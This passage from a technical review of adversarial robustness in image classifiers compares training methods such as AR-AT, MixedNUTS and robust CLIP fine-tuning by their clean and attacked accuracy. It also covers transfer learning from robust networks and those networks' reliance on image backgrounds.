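Stop-gradient removed most of the conflict between gradients but slightly lowered both accuracies, while separate normalisation raised both accuracies and hardly changed the conflict. Conflicting gradients alone are therefore a weak explanation of the trade-off. They seem to matter once the network has separate normalisation layers, because adding stop-gradient then raised both accuracies by more than a point. On CIFAR-100, however, the same addition raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 4.6 points but lowered its robust accuracy by 0.2.

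The full method, AR-AT, also trains a small extra network to predict $z$ from $z'$, which makes training steadier. With ResNet-18, its clean accuracy was 6.6 points higher than that of TRADES at about the same AutoAttack accuracy, and Waseda and colleagues report that it takes less compute to train. On Imagenette, ten easy classes from ImageNet, AR-AT scored 88.66% clean and 59.28% under AutoAttack, against 84.58% and 52.25% for plain adversarial training. These are among the clearest gains at fixed robustness, but the largest network in the main experiments is a WideResNet-34-10. The method also can't be applied directly to transformers, which normally have no batch normalisation layers, and the most robust models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are now transformers.

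### Adversarial images as a way to raise clean accuracy

AdvProp, which Cihang Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses attacked images as extra training data to raise accuracy on natural images. In each training step, natural images pass through one set of normalisation layers and attacked images through another, while both update the same remaining weights. The shared weights can learn useful patterns from attacked images without those images distorting the normalisation statistics for natural ones. At test time, the network uses the normalisation layers for natural images.

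Training on attacks can therefore help clean accuracy, but this doesn't make robustness free, because the network that gains clean accuracy need not resist attacks. Waseda and colleagues showed how far apart the two can be by switching the normalisation layers of a trained AR-AT network:

| Normalisation layers at test time | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| For attacked images | 87.93% | 52.13% |
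| For natural images | 92.84% | 1.98% |

All the other weights are the same in both rows. AR-AT has the same split layers as AdvProp. To get both 92.84% and 52.13%, a single system would need a detector to identify which images an attacker had altered and choose the layers accordingly. An attacker could then try to fool the detector too.

### Combining two classifiers at test time

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines a standard network and a robust one, both already trained, without training either further. The method relies on the fact that a robust network is usually much more confident when it is right, even under attack, than when it is wrong on a natural image. A standard network under attack, by contrast, is often wrong with almost complete confidence.

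The method has four steps:

1. The standard network gives all its probability to its preferred class, so its confidence no longer matters.
2. A formula with three adjustable numbers transforms the robust network's scores, making confident predictions more confident and doubtful ones less so.
3. The system mixes the two sets of probabilities, giving weight $1-\alpha$ to the standard network and α, at least one half, to the robust one.
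4. The class with the highest total is the answer.

When the networks disagree, the robust network's choice is the final answer if its probability for that choice exceeds its probability for the other network's choice by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. If α is 0.6, the required lead is 0.67. Suppose the standard network gives 100% to "dog". If the robust network gives 90% to "cat" and 5% to "dog", the weighted totals are 0.54 and 0.43, and the answer is "cat". If it gives 60% and 30%, the totals are 0.36 and 0.58, and the answer is "dog". The standard network can thus correct mistakes that the robust network makes with low confidence on natural images, without changing the robust network's high-confidence answers under attack.

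On CIFAR-100, the mixture scored 83.08% on natural images and 41.80% under attack, which is 7.86 points higher and 0.87 points lower than the best single robust network of the time, a WideResNet-70-16. If all errors are equally bad, the mixture is the better choice unless attackers alter more than 90% of the inputs. On ImageNet, a mixture of a ConvNeXt V2-L and a Swin-L scored 81.48% on natural images and 58.50% under attack, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for a robust Swin-L alone.

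Assigning all the standard network's probability to one class blocks gradients, which can make a defence look stronger than it is, as happened with MeanSparse. Yatong Bai and colleagues therefore supplemented the usual AutoAttack test with attacks designed to get around this step. Choosing the method's numerical settings requires attacking 1,000 images, which took about one hour for CIFAR-100 and three for ImageNet on a single graphics processor. Every prediction also requires running two networks.

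On CIFAR-10, the mixture scored 95.19% and 69.71%, and a single network, the ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues, has since done better on both.

### Stronger attacks and stronger baselines

Some apparent gains shrink or disappear under AutoAttack. In Yanyun Wang and colleagues' tests, MART, a variant of TRADES that concentrates on misclassified images, raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under ten steps of PGD from 51.81% to 53.61%. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 46.70%, compared with 46.74% for plain adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was five points lower. In Yisen Wang and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 trained with Pang and colleagues' SCORE method had an accuracy of 42.73% under PGD but 32.70% under AutoAttack, although Pang and colleagues' own networks did much better under AutoAttack. The gains of AR-AT, Generalist and *Robust Alignment* over their own baselines remain under AutoAttack.

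The baselines are less reliable. The table collects AutoAttack results for 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Rows marked with an asterisk use PreActResNet-18, a slightly different design.

| Training method | Reported by | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Waseda and colleagues | 83.77% | 42.42% |
| Plain adversarial training | Wang and Wang | 84.32% | 44.37% |
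| Plain adversarial training | Yanyun Wang and colleagues | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| Plain, with averaged weights* | Yanyun Wang and colleagues | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| Generalist | Wang and Wang | 89.09% | 46.07% |
| AR-AT | Waseda and colleagues | 87.82% | 49.02% |
| AR-AT, with averaged weights | Waseda and colleagues | 86.44% | 50.28% |
| *Robust Alignment*, strongest version* | Yanyun Wang and colleagues | 82.76% | 51.65% |

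The robust accuracy of plain adversarial training varies by 4.3 points between teams, which is more than many papers report as progress. Averaging the network's weights over the course of training is simple, takes little extra compute, and brings robust accuracy to 49.89%. This averaged version is the fairer baseline for Generalist, which also averages weights. Compared with this baseline, Generalist gains 5.6 points of clean accuracy but loses 3.8 points of robust accuracy. Only AR-AT with averaged weights beats the baseline on both measures, by 2.9 points of clean accuracy and 0.4 points of robust accuracy. None of the four new entries beats another on both measures.

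There is little evidence on how well these methods work with large models. The strongest results for AR-AT and *Robust Alignment* are on small images or easy classes, with networks far smaller than the leading robust ones. Generalist has small gains on ImageNet with two older network designs. MixedNUTS works with large networks, but it combines models that are already trained instead of improving training. Of the training methods in this section, TRADES has the best record with large networks, since Bartoldson and colleagues used its loss for their largest CIFAR-10 networks.

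### What the gains imply for the four explanations

Better training methods can avoid part of the loss in clean accuracy, though perhaps not all of it. In Waseda and colleagues' experiments, TRADES and AR-AT gave ResNet-18 nearly the same robustness, but TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 12.9 points and AR-AT by 6.4, compared with 94.17% for the team's standard ResNet-18. The images and network design were the same, so about half of the TRADES loss came from the training method. This directly supports the view that models and training methods cause much of the conflict between accuracy and robustness. At most the remaining 6.4 points could be due to the task itself at this level of robustness, and results from networks trained with more data suggest that the true figure is lower.

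The gains came without additional images, so a shortage of examples is less likely to be the only cause. Data and method can still interact, because a good method may learn more from the same images. To separate their effects, researchers could test AR-AT or Generalist with millions of generated images. If the advantage over TRADES disappeared, the methods would mainly be compensating for a lack of data. Wang and Wang's results for robust self-training fit the view that data matters too. Without its unlabelled images, robust self-training had 37.68% AutoAttack accuracy on a ResNet-18, compared with 44.37% for plain adversarial training.

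The gains in *Robust Alignment* are also small for larger networks, so these results add little to the ResNet-18 evidence described earlier for the view that the definition of robustness is too strict. Either the definition causes little of the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, or the method removes only a small part of its effect.

MixedNUTS pairs a standard network with a robust one. The pair classifies natural CIFAR-100 images more accurately than the robust network alone and keeps nearly all of that network's robustness. One explanation is that training failed to give the robust network abilities that are compatible with resisting attack. However, the pair also has more weights than either network alone, and the standard network can benefit from pretraining on a larger collection of images. A fairer test of the training method would compare the pair with a single robust network of the same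 total size, trained on all the images that either network had seen.

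## Accuracy of robust models on unfamiliar natural images

Nearly all the clean accuracies so far come from test images that researchers collected in the same way as the training images. A product's users take photographs in other places, with other cameras and often of other things. A robust network could lose less accuracy on their photographs, or even gain some, if it ignores details that matter only in its own dataset. But it may also have learned to rely on the wrong parts of the picture, which could make it lose more.

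### Robust ImageNet networks on new tasks

Developers with few labelled pictures usually adapt a network already trained on ImageNet to their own task, which is called transfer learning. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared standard and robust networks as starting points for 12 tasks, including the two CIFAR datasets and collections of aircraft, food, pets and birds. They adapted each network both by fixed-feature transfer, which trains only a new final layer, and by full-network transfer, which lets all the weights change.

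The team trained ResNets of four sizes on ImageNet, with standard training and with ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. For each task they compared the best standard network with the best robust one, averaging over ten runs. These are the clean accuracies on half of the tasks, with the average for all 12:

| New task | Frozen, standard | Frozen, robust | Full, standard | Full, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
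| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Caltech-256 (general objects) | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| Average of 12 tasks | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

With frozen features, the robust network scored higher on every task, but by less than 0.25 points on three of them. With full-network transfer, it led by about 0.5 to 3 points on eight tasks and practically tied on the other four. Robust networks were also the better starting point for systems that locate and outline objects in a scene.

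These gains occurred despite a large drop in ImageNet accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 scored 54.53% on ImageNet, compared with 75.80% for the standard version. With frozen features, however, the robust model scored 93.68% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.16% for the standard one.

Most of the best-performing networks were only slightly robust, however. The best ℓ2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but for the other tasks it was usually about ten times smaller. A ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 0.1 or 0.25 loses less than two points of accuracy on ImageNet, but that budget is far below the ℓ2 budget of 3 that researchers commonly use to test ImageNet models. When Salman and colleagues trained a DenseNet-161 with a budget of 3, full-network transfer accuracy rose by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, but fell by 0.4 to 2.7 points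 on the five other tasks they list for that network.

They attribute this to some tasks depending on finer details than others. To feed a 32-pixel CIFAR image to an ImageNet network, they had to make each side seven or eight times as long. That multiplies the ℓ2 distance between any two images by about the same factor, so even a large training budget is small compared with the differences between classes. Two types of aircraft, however, may differ only in details that a network trained with a large budget has learned to ignore. To test this explanation, the team shrank the images of all 12 datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Accuracy then varied with the training budget in almost the same way for every dataset as for CIFAR.

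Salman and colleagues don't regard this as conclusive, but it may help explain the gains on CIFAR. Enlarged images contain no fine detail, which standard ImageNet networks rely on heavily, so part of the 14-point lead with frozen features probably reflects how poorly those networks handle blurry input. The lead shrank to one point once all the weights could adapt.

The ImageNet accuracy that robust models lose still matters for transfer. Among six further designs compared at a fixed perturbation budget of 3, ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41.03% to 66.12%, and CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer rose almost steadily with it, from 95.99% to 98.67%. A training method that recovers clean accuracy without losing robustness should therefore improve transfer too.

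The team measured only clean accuracy on the new tasks, so these figures don't show whether the adapted classifiers resisted attack. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues had tried to transfer robustness too, in *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019). Their CIFAR classifiers built on a robust ImageNet network were considerably more accurate on natural images than networks adversarially trained on CIFAR from scratch, but less robust. With very few training images per class, the transferred classifiers were both more accurate and more robust. According to Salman and colleagues, the 2019 paper also found that a standard ImageNet network gives higher clean accuracy than a robust one, whereas Salman and colleagues found the opposite.

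### Reliance on backgrounds

Camels usually stand on sand and ships usually float on water, so a classifier can score well by using the background. Researchers call such a clue a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the dataset without being part of what the label means. They call the features of the object itself core features.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested whether adversarial training changes the balance between the two. They compared 20 robust ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks with a standard network of each design. The robust networks of each design were trained with five ℓ2 and five ℓ∞ budgets.

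ImageNet-9 groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a new background. One version takes the background from another picture of the same class, and the other takes it from a picture of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a network depends on backgrounds that fit the object. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger difference than the standard ones. The ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds were switched to random ones, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

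A second dataset, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. The team trained a new final layer on these images and tested it on equal numbers of matching and mismatched images. Mismatched backgrounds reduced accuracy more for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks than for the standard ones.

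Both datasets are photomontages, so results on real photographs matter more. ObjectNet consists of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, from odd angles and against varied backgrounds. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to ordinary ImageNet images, leaving each object in its usual surroundings. Robust networks start with lower ImageNet accuracy, so Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on these datasets by its ImageNet accuracy. The resulting ratio was about the same for robust and standard networks on ImageNet-C, but lower for robust networks on ObjectNet. The drop in accuracy on ordinary test images therefore understates the drop on photographs with unusual settings. ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and rotation, so backgrounds may not explain all of the extra drop.

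The team explained the effect with a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from features $X$. If the weights are θ, an attacker with budget ε can shift the prediction by ε times a norm of the weights, so the average loss under the worst attack is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle| + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2\Big].$$

$\|\theta\|_q$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights for an ℓ2 attack, and the sum of the weights' absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack.

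Suppose $Y$ equals a core feature with variance 1, and a spurious feature equals the core feature plus noise of standard deviation 0.5. One model gives the core feature a weight of 1. Another gives each feature a weight of one half. With ε = 1, their average squared errors are:

| Inputs | Core feature only | Half weight on each |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0 | 0.06 |
| Under ℓ2 attack | 1.00 | 0.84 |
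| Under ℓ∞ attack | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| Natural, spurious feature no longer related to core | 0 | 0.56 |

Splitting the weight makes the model harder to attack in the ℓ2 norm, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features. ℓ2 training therefore favours the second model, whose error on natural inputs rises ninefold when the correlation breaks. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full budget, so splitting the weight does not help unless the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core one. If it were three times as large, the model would need only a third of the weight on it, and the error under ℓ∞ attack would fall to 0.77. This matches the weaker and less regular effect in the ℓ∞ networks.

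Moayeri and colleagues also produced the effect in reverse. They tinted CIFAR-10 training images slightly red for five classes and slightly green for the other five, and varied the share of exceptions. Networks trained on the data with the most reliable tint were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the tint too. This is a clear counterexample to other work that had blamed adversarial vulnerability on spurious features. A network can gain robustness by relying on a background that fills half the picture, because the background is much harder to disguise with small pixel changes than the brittle textures that Ilyas and colleagues studied, which an attacker can easily reverse.

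### Why both findings can be true

In the transfer tests, Salman and colleagues retrained at least the final layer on each new task and tested the networks on pictures from the same collection. Backgrounds that predicted the class in training still predicted it in the test, so relying on them did no harm. Among the background tests, by contrast, ObjectNet and ImageNet-9 break the link between object and background after training. In the Waterbirds test, the new final layer was trained on pictures in which the background nearly always matched the class, so little in the retraining favored ignoring backgrounds.

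Most of the best transfer results came from weakly robust networks, which are trained with a small perturbation budget, but dependence on backgrounds grew almost steadily as the budget increased. A network trained with a small budget could transfer well and depend on backgrounds only slightly more than a standard one.

A developer can therefore reasonably start from a robust network when labelled images for the new task are available and resemble those the product will receive. Without retraining, the network's accuracy on unusual scenes may be even lower than its ImageNet score suggests.

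### CLIP and zero-shot classification

The model CLIP learned from more than 400 million pictures and their captions on the web instead of from a fixed list of labels. Its image encoder and text encoder turn pictures and text into vectors of the same length. Training with a contrastive loss adjusted both encoders so that each picture's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

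To classify a picture $x$, CLIP needs only the names of the classes. A program puts each name $c$ into a sentence such as "This is a photo of a dog" and picks the class whose sentence has the vector closest in direction to the picture's:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{c}\ \frac{\langle f(x),\,g(c)\rangle}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(c)\|},$$

where $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ the text encoder. Accuracy on a dataset that the model did not train on is called zero-shot accuracy.

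CLIP is as vulnerable as other undefended networks. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that its average zero-shot accuracy on 14 datasets fell from 62.03% to 0.05% under AutoAttack with a budget of only 1/255. Training a robust CLIP from scratch would take enormous computation, so most teams fine-tune the finished model, which means adversarially training its image encoder for a short time.

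Fine-tuning puts zero-shot accuracy at particular risk because this ability comes from the variety of the original web data, and brief training on a narrower dataset can damage it, even when the images are natural. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder on 100,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 59.75% to 67.19%, but its average accuracy on the 14 other datasets fell to 60.46%. The same amount of training on captioned web pictures left that average at 62.14%. Users of a zero-shot model cannot repair the damage as Salman and colleagues did, because they have no labelled pictures to train a new final layer.

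### TeCoA, FARE and PMG-AFT

Three published methods differ mainly in what they ask of an attacked picture. All of them keep the text encoder fixed.

TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023) is ordinary adversarial training with the dataset's class sentences as labels, so the encoder learns to match each attacked picture to the correct sentence. The training objective does not compare the encoder with the original CLIP, so the encoder may discard anything that does not help it classify the fine-tuning dataset.

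FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), needs no labels. If $f_0$ is the original image encoder and $f_\theta$ the one in training, its target is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

The attack is designed to move the picture's vector as far as possible from the one the original CLIP produced, and training moves it back. Because the attacker may also leave the picture unchanged, the same target keeps the vectors of natural pictures close to the originals. That should preserve zero-shot accuracy on any set of classes.

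PMG-AFT, by Sibo Wang and colleagues (2024), adds two penalties to TeCoA's loss. The first penalizes differences between the new model's class probabilities for an attacked picture and the original CLIP's probabilities for the same attacked picture. The second penalizes differences between the new model's probabilities for the attacked and natural versions.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, fine-tuned with each method on ImageNet for one epoch and tested the resulting models on 15 other datasets. The attack was 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255. Their published robust averages for these four models appear to include ImageNet, so the last column gives averages recalculated over only the 15 other datasets.

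| Model | Clean accuracy, 15 datasets | Robust accuracy, as published | Robust accuracy, 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.54% | 7.85% | 8.12% |
| TeCoA | 53.58% | 31.29% | 31.47% |
| FARE | 58.29% | 30.86% | 31.19% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.99% | 32.78% | 32.97% |

FARE and TeCoA were almost equally robust, but FARE lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy and TeCoA lost 9.0. Staying close to the original vectors, as FARE does, therefore halved the loss in this comparison. PMG-AFT was the most robust by at least 1.5 points but lost 7.6 points of clean accuracy.

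Jiacheng Zhang and colleagues describe the CLIP in the first row as fine-tuned on natural images, and its ImageNet accuracy of 67.41% fits that description. This makes it a good baseline for measuring how much accuracy models lose when trained on attacks, since it has had similar exposure to ImageNet. One of the 15 datasets, Tiny-ImageNet, is a reduced version of ImageNet, so it was not really new to any of the models.

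The ranking depends on the fine-tuning data. When the same team fine-tuned for ten epochs on Tiny-ImageNet instead, average clean accuracy was 43.08% for TeCoA, 37.42% for PMG-AFT and 58.68% for FARE. FARE's average was even higher than the 52.72% of a CLIP model fine-tuned on natural Tiny-ImageNet images. But its robust accuracy was only 17.88%, against 26.00% for TeCoA and 27.54% for PMG-AFT. The choice of dataset hardly affected FARE's clean accuracy, as one would expect of a method that copies the original encoder, but it greatly affected FARE's robustness.

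Jiacheng Zhang and colleagues also proposed a method called SAFT. A language model writes several descriptions of each class, a filter keeps the five that best fit the class name, and the attack moves the picture away from those five on average. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a version whose descriptions came from a model that had also seen sample pictures scored 63.69% on natural images and 31.67% under PGD, which would mean it gained robustness without losing any zero-shot accuracy.

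SAFT's robust figure calls for caution. SAFT builds on the loss of an earlier method, TGA-ZSR, and two teams got very different results when they tested TGA-ZSR with AutoAttack. Xing and colleagues measured 37.93% accuracy under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, which suggests that TGA-ZSR blocked PGD without becoming robust. Jiacheng Zhang and colleagues measured 28.89% for TGA-ZSR and 30.06% for SAFT under AutoAttack, after fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet. They give only PGD results for the ImageNet version of SAFT, the one with the high clean accuracy.

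### Fine-tuning on web images

Xing and colleagues argued in April 2026 that robust fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training more closely. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million captioned pictures from the web in place of ImageNet:

1. Take a batch of 256 pictures and their captions.
2. Search for changes to all the pictures together that most raise the contrastive loss, so that pictures match the wrong captions.
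3. Update the image encoder to match each attacked picture to its own caption again.

The full version adds two penalties. The output penalty works like the ones in PMG-AFT, but uses the batch's captions instead of class names. The feature penalty keeps the new encoder's vector for an attacked picture close to its vector for the natural picture and to the original CLIP's vector for the attacked picture.

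The team repeated the earlier methods on ImageNet and tested everything on 14 other datasets:

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.03% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% |
| AdvFLYP without penalties | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.84% | 37.74% |

The full version beat TeCoA and PMG-AFT on both averages. FARE kept the highest clean accuracy, but it was far less robust than the others here, unlike in Jiacheng Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison. The two teams used different attacks and training schedules, and FARE seems sensitive to the schedule.

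The losses behind these averages varied widely by dataset. TeCoA lost about 5 points on STL-10 and Caltech-101, two datasets of general objects whose classes resemble ImageNet's, but 18 points on car models and 28 on types of food. The full AdvFLYP lost 4 and 14 points on those last two. Training on web pictures thus helped most where ImageNet has few relevant examples, though not everywhere. On satellite images, all the robust models lost at least 8 points, and AdvFLYP lost nearly 14.

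Both the pictures and their captions might have contributed. When Xing and colleagues used the contrastive loss on ImageNet with ordinary class sentences, the results were no better than TeCoA's. When they instead had a language model write a separate description for each picture, AutoAttack accuracy reached 36.93%, closing most of the gap between PMG-AFT and the full AdvFLYP. Varied text therefore seems to account for much of the gain in robustness, although this version also had the feature penalty, which PMG-AFT lacks. Both accuracies kept improving as the team added more web pictures, up to the million it used.

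PMG-AFT also gives a clear warning about judging a robust model by its own test set. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was higher than the original CLIP's. On four collections that show ImageNet classes in unfamiliar ways, it was lower:

| Test images | CLIP | PMG-AFT | AdvFLYP, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75% | 61.74% | 52.43% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 65.10% | 59.94% | 60.40% |
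| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 39.47% | 36.91% | 37.07% |
| ObjectNet | 33.28% | 21.47% | 22.36% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that standard networks get wrong) | 29.71% | 12.32% | 13.32% |

PMG-AFT made CLIP robust and slightly raised CLIP's accuracy in the first row, but cut it by more than a third on ObjectNet. AdvFLYP did slightly better than PMG-AFT on all four unfamiliar collections despite its much lower ImageNet score, but training on web pictures hardly reduced the loss of accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Moayeri and colleagues also found, in a different kind of model, that robust networks do especially badly on ObjectNet.

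### The disagreement over penalties

Sibo Wang and colleagues, who introduced PMG-AFT, had reported that a penalty on outputs improves both robustness and clean accuracy and that a penalty on features improves neither. Xing and colleagues found a different division of labour in AdvFLYP. They then added the same two penalties to TeCoA:

| Penalty | AdvFLYP, clean | AdvFLYP, AutoAttack | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, AutoAttack |
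|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.27% | 34.94% | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| Outputs | 53.86% | 37.40% | 54.25% | 33.89% |
| Features | 57.50% | 35.01% | 52.31% | 32.94% |
| Both | 55.84% | 37.74% | 54.22% | 33.88% |

With web pictures, the output penalty raised robustness and slightly lowered clean accuracy. The feature penalty raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and left robustness unchanged. With TeCoA, the output penalty improved both measures, as Sibo Wang and colleagues had found, and the feature penalty helped by about a point or less. The two teams' results are therefore compatible, and the best penalty depends on the data and loss used with it.

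Xing and colleagues' explanation is that attacks on web pictures distort the image vectors more. TeCoA's attacks only have to change the ranking of a fixed list of classes, which may require only a small movement of the vectors. An attack on noisy web pictures and their captions can move the vectors much further, and an encoder trained on such vectors loses some of what it had learned. The feature penalty limits how far the vectors move.

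There is little direct evidence for this explanation. On 256 ImageNet pictures, the average angle between the vectors of the natural and attacked versions was about 34 degrees in the original CLIP, 6.8 in AdvFLYP and 5.6 in AdvFLYP with the penalties. Training and the penalties therefore both reduce the distortion. But the explanation is about the distortion that the two kinds of attack cause during training, which these figures don't compare.

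### Budgets in the CLIP studies

CLIP's robust accuracy of 38% cannot be compared directly with the 42% of the best CIFAR-100 WideResNet, because the main CLIP comparisons use an attack budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR and a quarter of that for ImageNet. When Xing and colleagues raised the budget to 2/255, the full AdvFLYP's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.74% to 20.35%, and at 4/255 it was 3.98%. TeCoA and PMG-AFT were below 3% at 4/255. All three had trained on attacks of only 1/255.

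The clean-accuracy losses aren't comparable either. FARE lost a few points to gain protection against very small changes, and CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was already much lower than that of a classifier trained for a single dataset. A fairer comparison would fine-tune CLIP at 4/255 and test it against perturbations of the same size.

### Robustness during ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change a model's robustness when it isn't intended as a defence. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) took a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million labelled images and fine-tuned it for new tasks using only natural images. They tested 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods, from retraining only the final layer to changing every weight. During training, they attacked the model as often as every 50 steps, using 15 steps of PGD at 1/255.

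Clean and robust accuracy rose together at first, but robust accuracy later fell. On Caltech-256, most of the methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10% by the end of training. The tradeoff was mild on CIFAR-10 and much sharper on datasets of bird species and dog breeds, where robustness fell steeply over the last ten points of clean accuracy gained.

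Kunyang Li and colleagues attribute the early rise to general features from the original training and the later fall to non-robust features of the new dataset. The timing and the sharper conflict on classes that differ in fine detail fit this explanation, but they are only indirect evidence because the team did not identify the features that the model gained in the later steps. The experiment also reveals little about whether accuracy requires such features, since ordinary training does not discourage a model from using them.

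The balance between accuracy and robustness depended on the fine-tuning method. On the two CIFAR datasets, the best balance came from changing only the bias terms, which are constants that a network adds at each layer. On the other three datasets, it came from Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules into the network. Changing every weight was worse than the best method on all five datasets. Stopping fine-tuning early would not be a defence, because even at peak robustness on Caltech-256, the model misclassified three quarters of the images under a very small attack.

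The team fine-tuned models on one of six kinds of picture, such as clip art, quick drawings or photographs, and tested them on the other five. Accuracy on the unfamiliar kinds rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, without the later collapse seen in resistance to attacks. Retraining only the final layer gave the lowest peak, 61% on average, and changing every weight gave the highest, 73%. Because changing every weight was a poor choice for resisting attacks, a developer who needs both kinds of robustness has to test for each separately.
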